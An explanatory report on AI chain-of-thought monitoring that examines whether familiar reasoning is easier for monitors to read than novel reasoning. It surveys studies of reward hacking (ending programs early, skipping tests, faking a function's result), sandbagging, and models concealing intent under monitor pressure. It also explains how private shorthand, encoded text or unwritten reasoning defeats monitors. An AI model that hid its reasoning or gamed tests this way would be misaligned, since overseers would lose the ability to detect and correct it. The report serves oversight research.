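# Familiar Procedures, Novel Reasoning and the Monitorability of AI Chains of Thought

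## How written reasoning is monitored, and the argument that familiarity helps

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a language model writes while it works on a task, before it gives an answer or takes an action. Companies that build advanced AI models check this text for misbehaviour, such as a coding model cheating on its tests. There is too much text for people to read, so other AI models do most of the reading. The person or model that reads it is called the monitor. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given property of a model's behaviour, and CoT monitorability is how well it can do so from the chain of thought.

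Explanations for why monitoring written reasoning works as well as it does are still partly conjecture. One hypothesis is that a model's written reasoning mostly repeats familiar procedures, which human authors have described many times, so a reader who knows them can follow along. If so, reasoning of a new kind, or reasoning compressed into a private shorthand, would be harder to monitor.

### From predicting text to writing out reasoning

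A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers show the network an enormous amount of text, most of it by people, and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). A network that has learned some algebra can more easily predict the next line of a worked algebra problem, and the same goes for legal arguments and bug reports. The trained network writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

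A language model can do only a limited amount of computation per token. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, in which information passes up through a fixed stack of layers and cannot come back down. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a result from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only if the model writes it out as text and reads it back in. People do much the same when they write down partial products while multiplying two long numbers. The chain of thought thus serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it.

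At first, users got models to reason in writing by asking them to "think step by step". Today's reasoning models are trained further with outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores only the result, such as whether the answer is right or the tests pass, and training makes the successful attempts more probable, including their reasoning. Because the checker doesn't score the reasoning itself, a chain of thought can contain things that would lose the model reward if they appeared in its answers, such as an intention to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares it to private thinking, which nobody punishes.

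Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, explain why reasoning that nobody grades would still be in readable English. Their explanation is close to the familiarity hypothesis. The model learned from human text, so the chains of thought that best help it reach a right answer are probably in human language and about the task, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever helps. In their example, a coding model has to make a set of tests pass. Once it has written that the job seems hard and that it might skip some tests, it is more likely to skip them than to fix the code honestly. Writing that thought down makes the cheating more likely and also reveals it to anyone reading the chain of thought.

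### What reading the reasoning adds

The usual monitor is a language model with a page or so of instructions. It receives a transcript and returns a verdict, and the developer can then block a suspect action, substitute a safer one or ask a person to review it. Baker and colleagues tried such a monitor at OpenAI while the company was training its then most advanced reasoning model. They were looking for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task to collect the reward without doing the task. The model had found two hacks that worked in nearly every coding environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the testing framework skip tests.

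Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o as the monitor, although it is a much weaker programmer than the model it was monitoring. One version of the monitor was given only the model's actions and final outputs, and the other was also given the chain of thought. Over all of training, the first version caught 60% of instances of the two hacks and the second caught 95%. The gap was wider for the early exit, at 40% against 93%. The monitor also flagged less widespread cheats. In one, the model wrote that the tests checked only a certain function, that a genuine solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" it, and then made the function always return true.

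These figures measure what the reasoning adds to the actions, since the better monitor had both. Its flags were slightly less precise (77% against 81%), but the comparison is rough. The researchers checked flags against a simple text search for the two known hacks, so a justified flag for some other cheat counted as a false alarm. The catch rates depend on the same search. For hacks that nobody has thought to search for, there is only the researchers' impression that the monitor missed few. In a separate set-up with a less advanced model, GPT-4o read only the chain of thought and still caught nearly every instance of one kind of test-tampering by the middle of training.

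So the reasoning held much information that the actions did not. Baker and colleagues did not test whether familiarity explains this, because they varied what the monitor could see without varying how familiar the reasoning was. Their monitor may have succeeded for the simpler reason that the model stated its intentions outright.

### Readable, complete, faithful

"Readable reasoning" can mean several things, and the familiarity hypothesis may hold for some of them and fail for others. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a language model to score each from 0 to 4. Their test cases include texts that have one property without the other. In one, they encoded a sound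 solution in Base64, a standard scheme that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The result is unreadable until decoded, but by their definition it has full coverage because it still contains every step. In another, they cut away more and more of the derivation from a chemistry problem about balancing a reaction, until all that remained was a legible statement of the intent to solve the problem, with none of the reasoning.

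A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output. It can be legible and complete without being faithful. On an easy question, a model may settle on the answer in its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and then write a derivation that played no part in producing it. A reader could still follow every line and reach the same answer. Emmons and colleagues try to avoid such cases by scoring only difficult problems that the model got right, where the model must have done the necessary reasoning somewhere and probably had to write it out. They do not try to score faithfulness itself, which would require an account of the model's internal computation that no one can yet give.

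Monitoring does not require perfect faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text is not fully faithful because it omits part of the computation, but a monitor that also knows the product loses nothing. This matters for the familiarity hypothesis because it shows how knowledge shared by the model and the monitor can make up for unwritten steps.

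Monitoring also depends on the monitor. If the model reasons in French, a monitor that knows only English will fail even though all the information is present, while one that knows French would succeed. Baker and colleagues use this idea to define a narrower and more usable notion of faithfulness. They call a chain of thought faithful with respect to some property, such as cheating, if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. If another monitor succeeds on a text where one failed, the information was there and the first monitor could not read it. When every available monitor fails, as would happen if a model reasoned in an unknown shorthand, nobody can tell whether the information is missing or in a form that no monitor has learned to read.

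### Putting a number on it

A monitor that flags everything catches every cheat, and a monitor that flags nothing never accuses an honest run. A useful score has to give both of them nothing. The one that OpenAI's researchers use, g-mean², is in its basic form the true positive rate (the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of honest runs that it clears):

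g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product. Squaring it leaves the product. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25, and the two useless monitors both score 0. The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is. Suppose 100 runs in 1,000 are dishonest. The monitor that scores 0.72 catches 80 of them but also flags 90 of the 900 honest runs, so more than half of its flags are false alarms. If cheating were rarer, its score would be the same but a larger share of its flags would be false alarms.

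To apply the formula, someone has to know which runs really had the property. OpenAI assembled 13 evaluations, which cover 24 environments, and sorted them by how they supply that knowledge:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint to a question, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
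- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solution paths, such as a mathematics problem that yields only to certain theorems. Experts list the paths, and the monitor has to say which one the model took.
- **Outcome-property.** A reliable test exists for some property of the output, such as whether the code cheats, and the monitor has to predict the result of that test.

Interventions need extra care because a single answer does not show whether the hint caused it. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it. The hint accounts for at least 40 of those 60 percentage points, or two thirds of the hinted answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) follows OpenAI's method, in which a useful monitor should flag at least that fraction. The true negative rate is calculated from answers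 both with and without the hint, so that a monitor cannot score well just by flagging nothing when there is no hint.

Chance can distort g-mean². If a hint has no effect, random variation will still make it look effective on about half of the questions, and a monitor then loses marks for failing to detect an influence that was never there. Guan and colleagues saw this with sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Over one long training run, the sandbagging score appeared to fall, as if the model were learning to hide what it was doing. When they looked at the samples, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and was making ordinary mistakes. They now use 60% of the samples for each question to decide whether the effect is real (it has to exceed 1.96 standard errors) and compute the score from the rest. With this correction, the later part of the run has too few valid questions to compute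 a score. A drop in g-mean² therefore does not by itself show that a model's reasoning has become harder to read.

### An opportunity that may not last

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues, a group of some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, described CoT monitoring as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. They gave two reasons why it can work. On some tasks, a model needs to write out its reasoning because the chain of dependent steps is too long to complete within its layers. On others, it could manage without doing so but tends to write its reasoning down anyway. The first reason gives firmer assurance, because a tendency could fade or a model could override it.

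When a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, useful information must pass through the text, but the model could in principle give words meanings of its own that no reader could recover. Korbak and colleagues think present models do not do this, because pretraining leaves them with a strong "natural language prior", an inclination to use words roughly as people do. This argument from familiarity concerns the language of the reasoning, and it provides much less evidence about whether the methods expressed in that language are familiar.

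The same dependence on human text explains part of Korbak and colleagues' worry. In earlier training, nearly all the pressure on a model came from data that people had written or judged. Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't tie the model to human text in this way, so enough of it might make the wording drift away from legible English. Developers might also reward the reasoning directly for being short or inoffensive, and Baker and colleagues had already found that a model learned to conceal its intent when a monitor's output affected its reward. New architectures might let models reason at length in their activations without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues also warn that, even now, clean-looking text is weak evidence of safety on tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which may include some dangerous ones.

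Developers now depend on the method. Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI uses it to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour in its frontier reasoning models and in the agents it runs internally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends making monitorability a key metric in decisions about development and deployment. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), from November, predicts that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models scale.

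### The familiarity argument, step by step

If familiarity is what keeps reasoning readable, it would help to say where the readable kind ends. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A model's written reasoning mostly applies procedures that it learned in training.
2. Text that applies such procedures is easy for a monitor to follow.
3. That text is what produces the model's answer or action.
4. Novel reasoning leaves this readable form, for strange wording, a hidden code or silence.

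Conclusion: familiar reasoning is more monitorable than novel reasoning.

The comparison in the conclusion rests on premises 2 to 4. Premise 1 determines how much present-day reasoning falls on the favourable side of that comparison, and so whether familiarity can explain why monitoring works now. Reasoning can be novel in its method, its wording or its notation. For example, a mathematician can present a new proof in plain English, and a bookkeeper can do routine sums in a shorthand that no colleague can read. Premise 4 therefore supports the conclusion only if new methods tend to come with unreadable wording or notation.

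Premise 1 would be weaker if models reasoned well on problems for which their training data contained no procedure. Researchers could test for this by tracing a solution to the training documents that most influenced it and checking whether any of them describes the method. They could also alter a stock problem so that the practised method gives the wrong answer, and check whether the model still uses it.

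The multiplication example partly supports premise 2, because a monitor that knows the procedure can fill in whatever the model leaves out. But it may also fill in a step that the model did not take, or overlook an error because the work looks routine. Evidence against the premise would be a monitor that does no better, or does worse, on familiar methods than on unfamiliar ones. The comparison has to hold difficulty constant, because unfamiliar problems are usually harder, and a monitor might struggle with them for that reason alone.

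Researchers can test more directly whether the text produces the answer. They can delete or change a step, let the model continue from the altered text, and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, premise 3 is doubtful. Monitoring would still catch a model that states its plan to cheat, even if it could have cheated without stating it. But a developer could infer less from text that contains nothing suspicious.

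Premise 4 could fail in two ways. Models might explain new methods in ordinary prose, in which case novelty would make monitoring only slightly harder. Or models might not write out their familiar reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists two basic ways for a chain of thought to become useless to a monitor: the model writes no reasoning at all, or it writes reasoning in an encoded form. Both could happen with familiar methods as well as novel ones. A model may be able to run a procedure without writing anything precisely because it has met that procedure many thousands of times. Familiarity would then make the reasoning harder to monitor, the reverse of the conclusion. Researchers could test this by forbidding written reasoning and comparing how far accuracy falls on familiar problems and on unfamiliar ones of the same length and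 difficulty.

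## Familiar procedures: how much of a model's reasoning comes from its training data

The first premise of the familiarity argument is that a model's written reasoning mostly applies procedures it learned in training. But reasoning can be familiar in several ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

### One sum, written four ways

A model that has to multiply 47 by 36 might write any of the following:

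| Version | What the model writes | What is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Partial products in plain words | "47 times 30 is 1410 and 47 times 6 is 282. Together they make 1692." | Nothing |
| Partial products in private shorthand | "vb 1410 kel 282 oss 1692" | Wording and notation |
| Difference of squares in plain words | "Halfway between 36 and 47 is 41.5, and each is 5.5 away from it. So the product is 41.5² − 5.5², which is 1722.25 − 30.25, or 1692." | Method |
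| Answer alone | "1692" | Impossible to tell |

The shorthand hides the most ordinary way to multiply. Its made-up terms are new notation, but a model could make its working just as private with new wording, by giving everyday words its own meanings (say, "river" for "times 30"). Few people would multiply using the difference of squares, but anyone who remembers some algebra can follow it. The model may have used any method to reach the bare answer, or simply remembered it.

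Problems can also be familiar or unfamiliar. The problem 47 × 36 probably appears somewhere in any large collection of web text, and the product of two random twenty-digit numbers almost certainly does not, but the method of partial products solves both. A model can therefore solve a new problem without using a new method, so success on unseen problems is not evidence against premise 1, which is about methods.

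### Tracing answers back to training documents

The most direct way to find out where a method came from is to look for the training documents behind it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion. In principle, they could have deleted a document from the training data, trained the model again and seen how its answers changed. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect from the finished model:

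I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here x is a training document and θ stands for the trained weights. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. L measures how badly the model predicts the document, and the gradient ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that loss fastest. Giving the document more weight in training would move θ the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss over all the training data curves as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks any movement that would worsen the model's predictions on other documents. ∇f converts the movement of the weights into a change in f, which here measures the log-probability of the model's own answer, including its written reasoning. A score of 1 means the document raises that log-probability by 1.

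The exact Hessian of a model this size is far too large to compute, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it. They considered only the feed-forward parts of the network and left out attention, which moves information between tokens. To test the influence scores, they used them to choose which documents to remove from a 7B model's fine-tuning data, then retrained the model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

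They then scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining data, against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. A typical factual question asked for the name and height of the world's tallest mountain. Half of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line between two points. The rest were two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one.

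Each question had its own list of 5 million scores, and the researchers compared the lists. When two questions needed the same procedure with different numbers, their scores were usually correlated, so a document that helped with one tended to help with the other. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation. Similar phrasing doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because control questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning mostly showed no correlation either. Part of the effect seemed to come from the way the documents set out their steps.

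They also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. They found the answers to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model, both times with the steps scattered over separate documents, and never with the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, results of individual steps appeared in lower-ranked documents, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample. The high-ranking documents often described the method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included documents that showed how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics. One was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line, which divides the difference in y by the difference in x.

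Premise 1 looks right for these questions. The models seem to have learned a general procedure from many documents and applied it to new numbers, much as in the first row of the table. But the questions were favourable to the premise, because the researchers chose tasks that the models already got right at least 80% of the time, and thousands of web pages teach the procedures. The study therefore doesn't show what a model does when no document describes a suitable method.

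Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that the models might instead depend on documents too rare to appear in it. They think this is unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant and the math problems were simple. More important for this report, they did not trace the influence of fine-tuning data, and their models predate the reinforcement learning that produces today's long chains of thought.

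### Where training data are scarce

If models depend on procedures they have often seen, they should do worse where examples are rare. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests this with 80 short programming problems, such as adding two integers or checking that brackets balance. It uses the same problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which were designed to be strange. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub has 684,596 repositories tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays.

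The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. With the documentation in the prompt, the highest score in the esoteric languages was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98 after up to five rounds of interpreter feedback. No model solved a problem in these languages above the easiest of the four difficulty levels. Adding three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

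This test used familiar problems and algorithms but unfamiliar notation, and GPT-5.4's errors were consistent with that. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it typically recognised the right kind of algorithm but mistranslated it, for instance by moving one memory cell too far. In the three rarest languages, most of its programs broke the language's rules and never ran.

However, these languages are hard by design as well as rare. Even a person fluent in Brainfuck would find it laborious to sort a list in it. The scores also do not follow rarity closely. Models did better in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories, than in Brainfuck, which has more than twenty times as many.

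In March 2026, the best score in any one language listed on the *EsoLang-Bench* project page was 13.8%, by OpenAI's coding agent Codex in Brainfuck. By June, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reported in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* that GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% over four of the languages and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. Their agents could run code without limit, keep files between problems and make three submissions per problem.

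The two strongest agents often solved problems by avoiding writing directly in the unfamiliar language. In one case, Opus wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. The Python code could name memory cells and reuse working parts, while anyone writing Brainfuck directly has to keep track of these unaided. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, Opus went from solving 64 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python, so the agents needed a familiar language but not Python in particular.

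This supports premise 1 in a way that the low scores alone did not, because the agents responded to an unfamiliar notation by turning the task into one for which they had practised methods. Under the ban, however, they still solved about a third of the problems directly, many more than the five that GPT-5.4 had solved in Brainfuck in the earlier test. This suggests that a model can learn a good deal of a rare notation as it works if it gets enough feedback.

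Sharma and colleagues gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a written description of the generator strategy, and it still solved 12 Brainfuck problems. With a library of working helper code, but no solutions, it solved 64. A model can therefore be familiar with a procedure without being able to carry it out, which is one reason why finding a method in the training data does not establish that a model can use it.

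### Does reinforcement learning add methods or select them?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards any method that works, so it could in principle strengthen one that no person has written down. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Much of the debate relies on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a trained model solves a problem that the base model (the model before this training) also solves once in 200 attempts, training may only have made an existing method more likely.

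Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly all the ones that the trained model could.

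A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest competition problems it had solved. In five of six clear cases, at least one chain of thought was correct. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning selects among reasoning paths the base model already has. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

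There is a simple reason why training might be confined in this way. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a small constant)

If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward is 0 and so is the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to avoid this by showing models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the edge of their ability before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Across five models, their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning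 lowered it by 0.5. Adding a few written examples therefore led to an improvement that reward alone had not produced, which fits the premise well.

Accuracy can also rise for reasons that have little to do with method. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the reasoning models from which their developers had trained them, and split each gain into three parts:

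- **Finishing** is giving an answer before the token limit.
- **Reliability** is being right once finished.
- **Reach** is solving problems that the original model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same count in reverse.

On physics problems, at the token limits used in training, finishing added an average of 1.7 percentage points, reliability added 2.6 and reach added 0.3. Reach added no more than 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of these held up under further sampling or a reading of the solutions. In a random sample of apparently new steps that a human had confirmed, nine in ten also appeared in the original model's attempts.

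In a more controlled experiment, reinforcement learning taught a model to select between strategies it already knew. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, invented arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10, so that a small model could not use the arithmetic it already knew. They taught it to work forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both, and then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems. The model that knew both strategies learned which to use on each kind of problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. Models that knew only one levelled off at about 60% (forwards) and 50% (backwards), and made essentially no progress on the kind of problem that suited the other strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy emerge.

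### When a new combination counts as a new method

Most replies to Yue and colleagues report that reinforcement learning teaches models to combine what they already know. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small functions that transform a string of letters. With reinforcement learning, a model that already knew two functions learned to apply one to the result of the other, in pairings it had not practised. It could then handle chains of more than two functions. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

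Less artificial tasks have produced similar results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to build expressions with structures that were not in the training data, although they still had trouble with some deeply nested ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 30B model scored 78.4% on chains of three mathematics problems after training on joined pairs, compared with 58.5% after training on single problems.

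*OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills often failed to combine them. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a qualitatively different strategy.

The clearest case of new reasoning is in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers pretrained a small model on examples that applied invented rules for rewriting strings of letters, one rule at a time, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the final letter and a valid format. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than 256 tokens.

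The model learned to merge steps. Suppose one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". After enough reinforcement learning, the model went from "bae" to "a" in one written step, a step it had never seen in pretraining. On the two hardest groups of problems, the pretrained model found no solutions in 1,024 attempts at each, while the model trained with reinforcement learning reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same kind of merged step when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

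The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In the experiments where reinforcement learning produced something new, it did so by combining parts the model already had. The camps still dispute whether a new combination was "already there" in the base model. Pass@k cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how many attempts are allowed. Yue and colleagues point out that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct solution. If a combination appears once in 100 attempts, the base model plausibly had it already, but if it fails to appear in 1,024, it can be treated for practical purposes as a product of training.

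The small scale of these experiments is another reason for caution. The models had at most 32 billion weights, and several of the tasks were toy problems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change their result, and the leading companies' training runs are much larger than those in these experiments.

The merged steps show that premise 1 is ambiguous in a way that matters for monitoring. By the end of training, most of the merged steps the model wrote were ones it had used before. Read literally, the premise still holds, because the model had learned these procedures in training and applied them routinely. But no human author had described them, and the text left out the string in between. The familiarity argument assumes that the model and its monitor know the same procedures, but reinforcement learning can make a procedure familiar only to the model.

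### New theorems from known techniques

Open problems in mathematics may be a good place to look for new methods, though some problems listed as open already have published solutions. Tony Feng and colleagues used Google's Gemini to go through 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Sharma and Chopra's account of the work, which dates from January 2026, the system addressed 13 of them. It found existing published solutions to eight, and its solutions to the other five appeared to be new.

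Those five problems are unfamiliar, but the method used to solve each one could still be familiar, like partial products in the multiplication example. Human mathematicians also prove most new theorems by combining known results in a new order. Counting solved problems cannot show whether a model has done more than that. To find out, someone has to compare each proof's steps with the literature, much as Yang compared the steps of physics solutions with the original model's attempts.

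Known techniques can be combined to produce many new results. A thousand techniques can form a million ordered pairs and a billion ordered triples, so most combinations cannot have appeared in any training data. This means a long proof can be new as a whole even if every step is standard. A monitor that can recognize each technique could check such a proof line by line, but would have no familiar plan to compare it with.

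## Legibility: whether familiar reasoning is easier for a monitor to read

The second premise of the familiarity argument is that a monitor can easily follow text that applies familiar procedures. The best evidence would come from comparing texts that differ in familiarity but little else. Few such comparisons exist, but researchers have measured how readable chains of thought are, worked out what a monitor needs from them, and tried to read some novel reasoning.

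### Grading reasoning from 0 to 4

In the measure that Emmons and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, the imagined reader is the person who asked the question. An AI grader gives each chain of thought two scores:

| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gibberish, or a different language from the question | None of the necessary steps |
| 1 | Only small pieces make sense | A few of the relevant steps |
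| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't | Some relevant steps, but several important ones missing |
| 3 | Mostly clear, with occasional difficult phrases | Most of the necessary steps |
| 4 | Easy to follow throughout | All of the necessary steps |

The coverage score depends on the user's expertise. A text scores 4 if someone with that expertise could reach the same output without filling in any non-trivial step, and a step that is trivial for an engineer may not be for a schoolchild. The legibility score does not measure the quality of the reasoning, so a chain of thought that contains several wrong approaches can still score 4 if the reader can follow it.

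The grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a written prompt. Emmons and colleagues revised the prompt until the grader's scores for their chemistry examples matched their own, so a larger check on other material was better evidence of its accuracy. For this check, they took correctly answered questions from difficult benchmarks and damaged the reasoning automatically. To reduce legibility, they encoded the reasoning in Base64 or a simple letter cipher, rewrote it in an invented language, or replaced words with nonsensical ones that fitted the grammar. To reduce coverage, they deleted random paragraphs, an important step or the whole text. The original texts scored close to 100% on both measures. Garbled texts scored between 0 and 50% for legibility, while deletions lowered coverage but often left legibility high.

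They then graded five reasoning models on expert-level exam questions, competition mathematics and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and average coverage from 95.3% for Qwen3 to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No chain of thought scored below 2 for legibility. Those that lost marks were mostly circular or convoluted, and DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. The gaps in coverage were more serious. GPT-OSS 120B sometimes gave a final answer that did not appear in its reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes left out most of the calculations.

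Every model scored so close to full marks that there is little variation for familiarity to explain. Comparing the ARC-AGI puzzles with the exam questions would have been informative, because each puzzle follows a rule that the solver has to work out afresh, but the averages combine the two. The damaged texts do not show whether familiarity matters either, because they differed from the originals only in wording, notation or completeness, not in method. An unusual method explained in plain words could earn a 4 for legibility.

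The scores also come from favourable conditions. Emmons and colleagues graded only correct answers to benchmark questions, from models that had no reason to hide anything, and they warn that the measure may overestimate monitorability in practice. It may also underestimate monitorability in one respect, because an AI monitor can read some texts that a human user can't.

### The same information in two forms

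A text can be hard to monitor because it lacks the relevant information or because the monitor cannot extract it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) separates these two problems using mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is often measured in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

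Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output and Y the property that the monitor is looking for, such as cheating. A monitor that sees only the prompt will be right some of the time. The most that the chain of thought can add to the accuracy of an ideal monitor, δ, has a limit:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information between the property and the chain of thought once the prompt is known. (The formula uses natural units, in which one bit is about 0.69.) If it is zero, even an ideal monitor gains nothing from reading the reasoning. But a chain of thought can reveal plenty about the output without revealing anything about cheating, because outputs have many other features:

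I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The last term is the information the text carries about the output apart from the property. Information about the output is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. This qualifies a common argument for monitoring hard tasks. If a model needs its written reasoning to solve a task, the text must carry information about the output, but that information may not include the property being monitored.

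A small example shows how the two problems differ. Suppose a coding model attempts the same task many times. In half of its runs, it cheats by hard-coding the answers needed to pass the tests. Independently, it adds comments to half of its programs. The four kinds of output are equally likely, so specifying one takes 2 bits. The monitor can read English but not the model's private shorthand, in which "kel" means the model will cheat and "oss" means it won't.

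| What the chain of thought reveals | Information about the output | Information about cheating | Accuracy of an ideal monitor | Accuracy of the English-reading monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will cheat, in English | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| Whether the model will cheat, in shorthand | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| Whether the model will add comments, in English | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |

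No monitor could detect cheating from the remark about comments. The shorthand contains all the information needed to detect it, but the monitor does no better than chance.

Anwar and colleagues divide a practical monitor's error into two parts. The information gap measures how far the monitor's expectations about the output, after reading the text, differ from the model's actual probabilities. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges the output once it knows what the output will be. Together they limit how far the monitor can fall short of the ideal one:

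shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

When the model writes "kel", it will produce one of two kinds of output, each with probability ½. The monitor still assigns a probability of ¼ to each of the four kinds. The information gap is log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or 1 bit, which is all the information in the text. When the model states the same plan in English, the gap is zero. A monitor with a large elicitation error might understand the English plan perfectly but fail to recognize that hard-coding the answers is cheating.

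The familiarity argument is about the information gap. If the model and the monitor learned the same words and procedures from the same kind of human text, the monitor should have a good idea of where a piece of reasoning is heading. Familiarity therefore depends on the reader as well as the text, and a monitor can acquire it. In the example, one labelled run of each kind would be enough to teach the monitor the shorthand. A real shorthand would take more, but Anwar and colleagues suggest the same remedy of training the monitor on samples of the model's reasoning and outputs.

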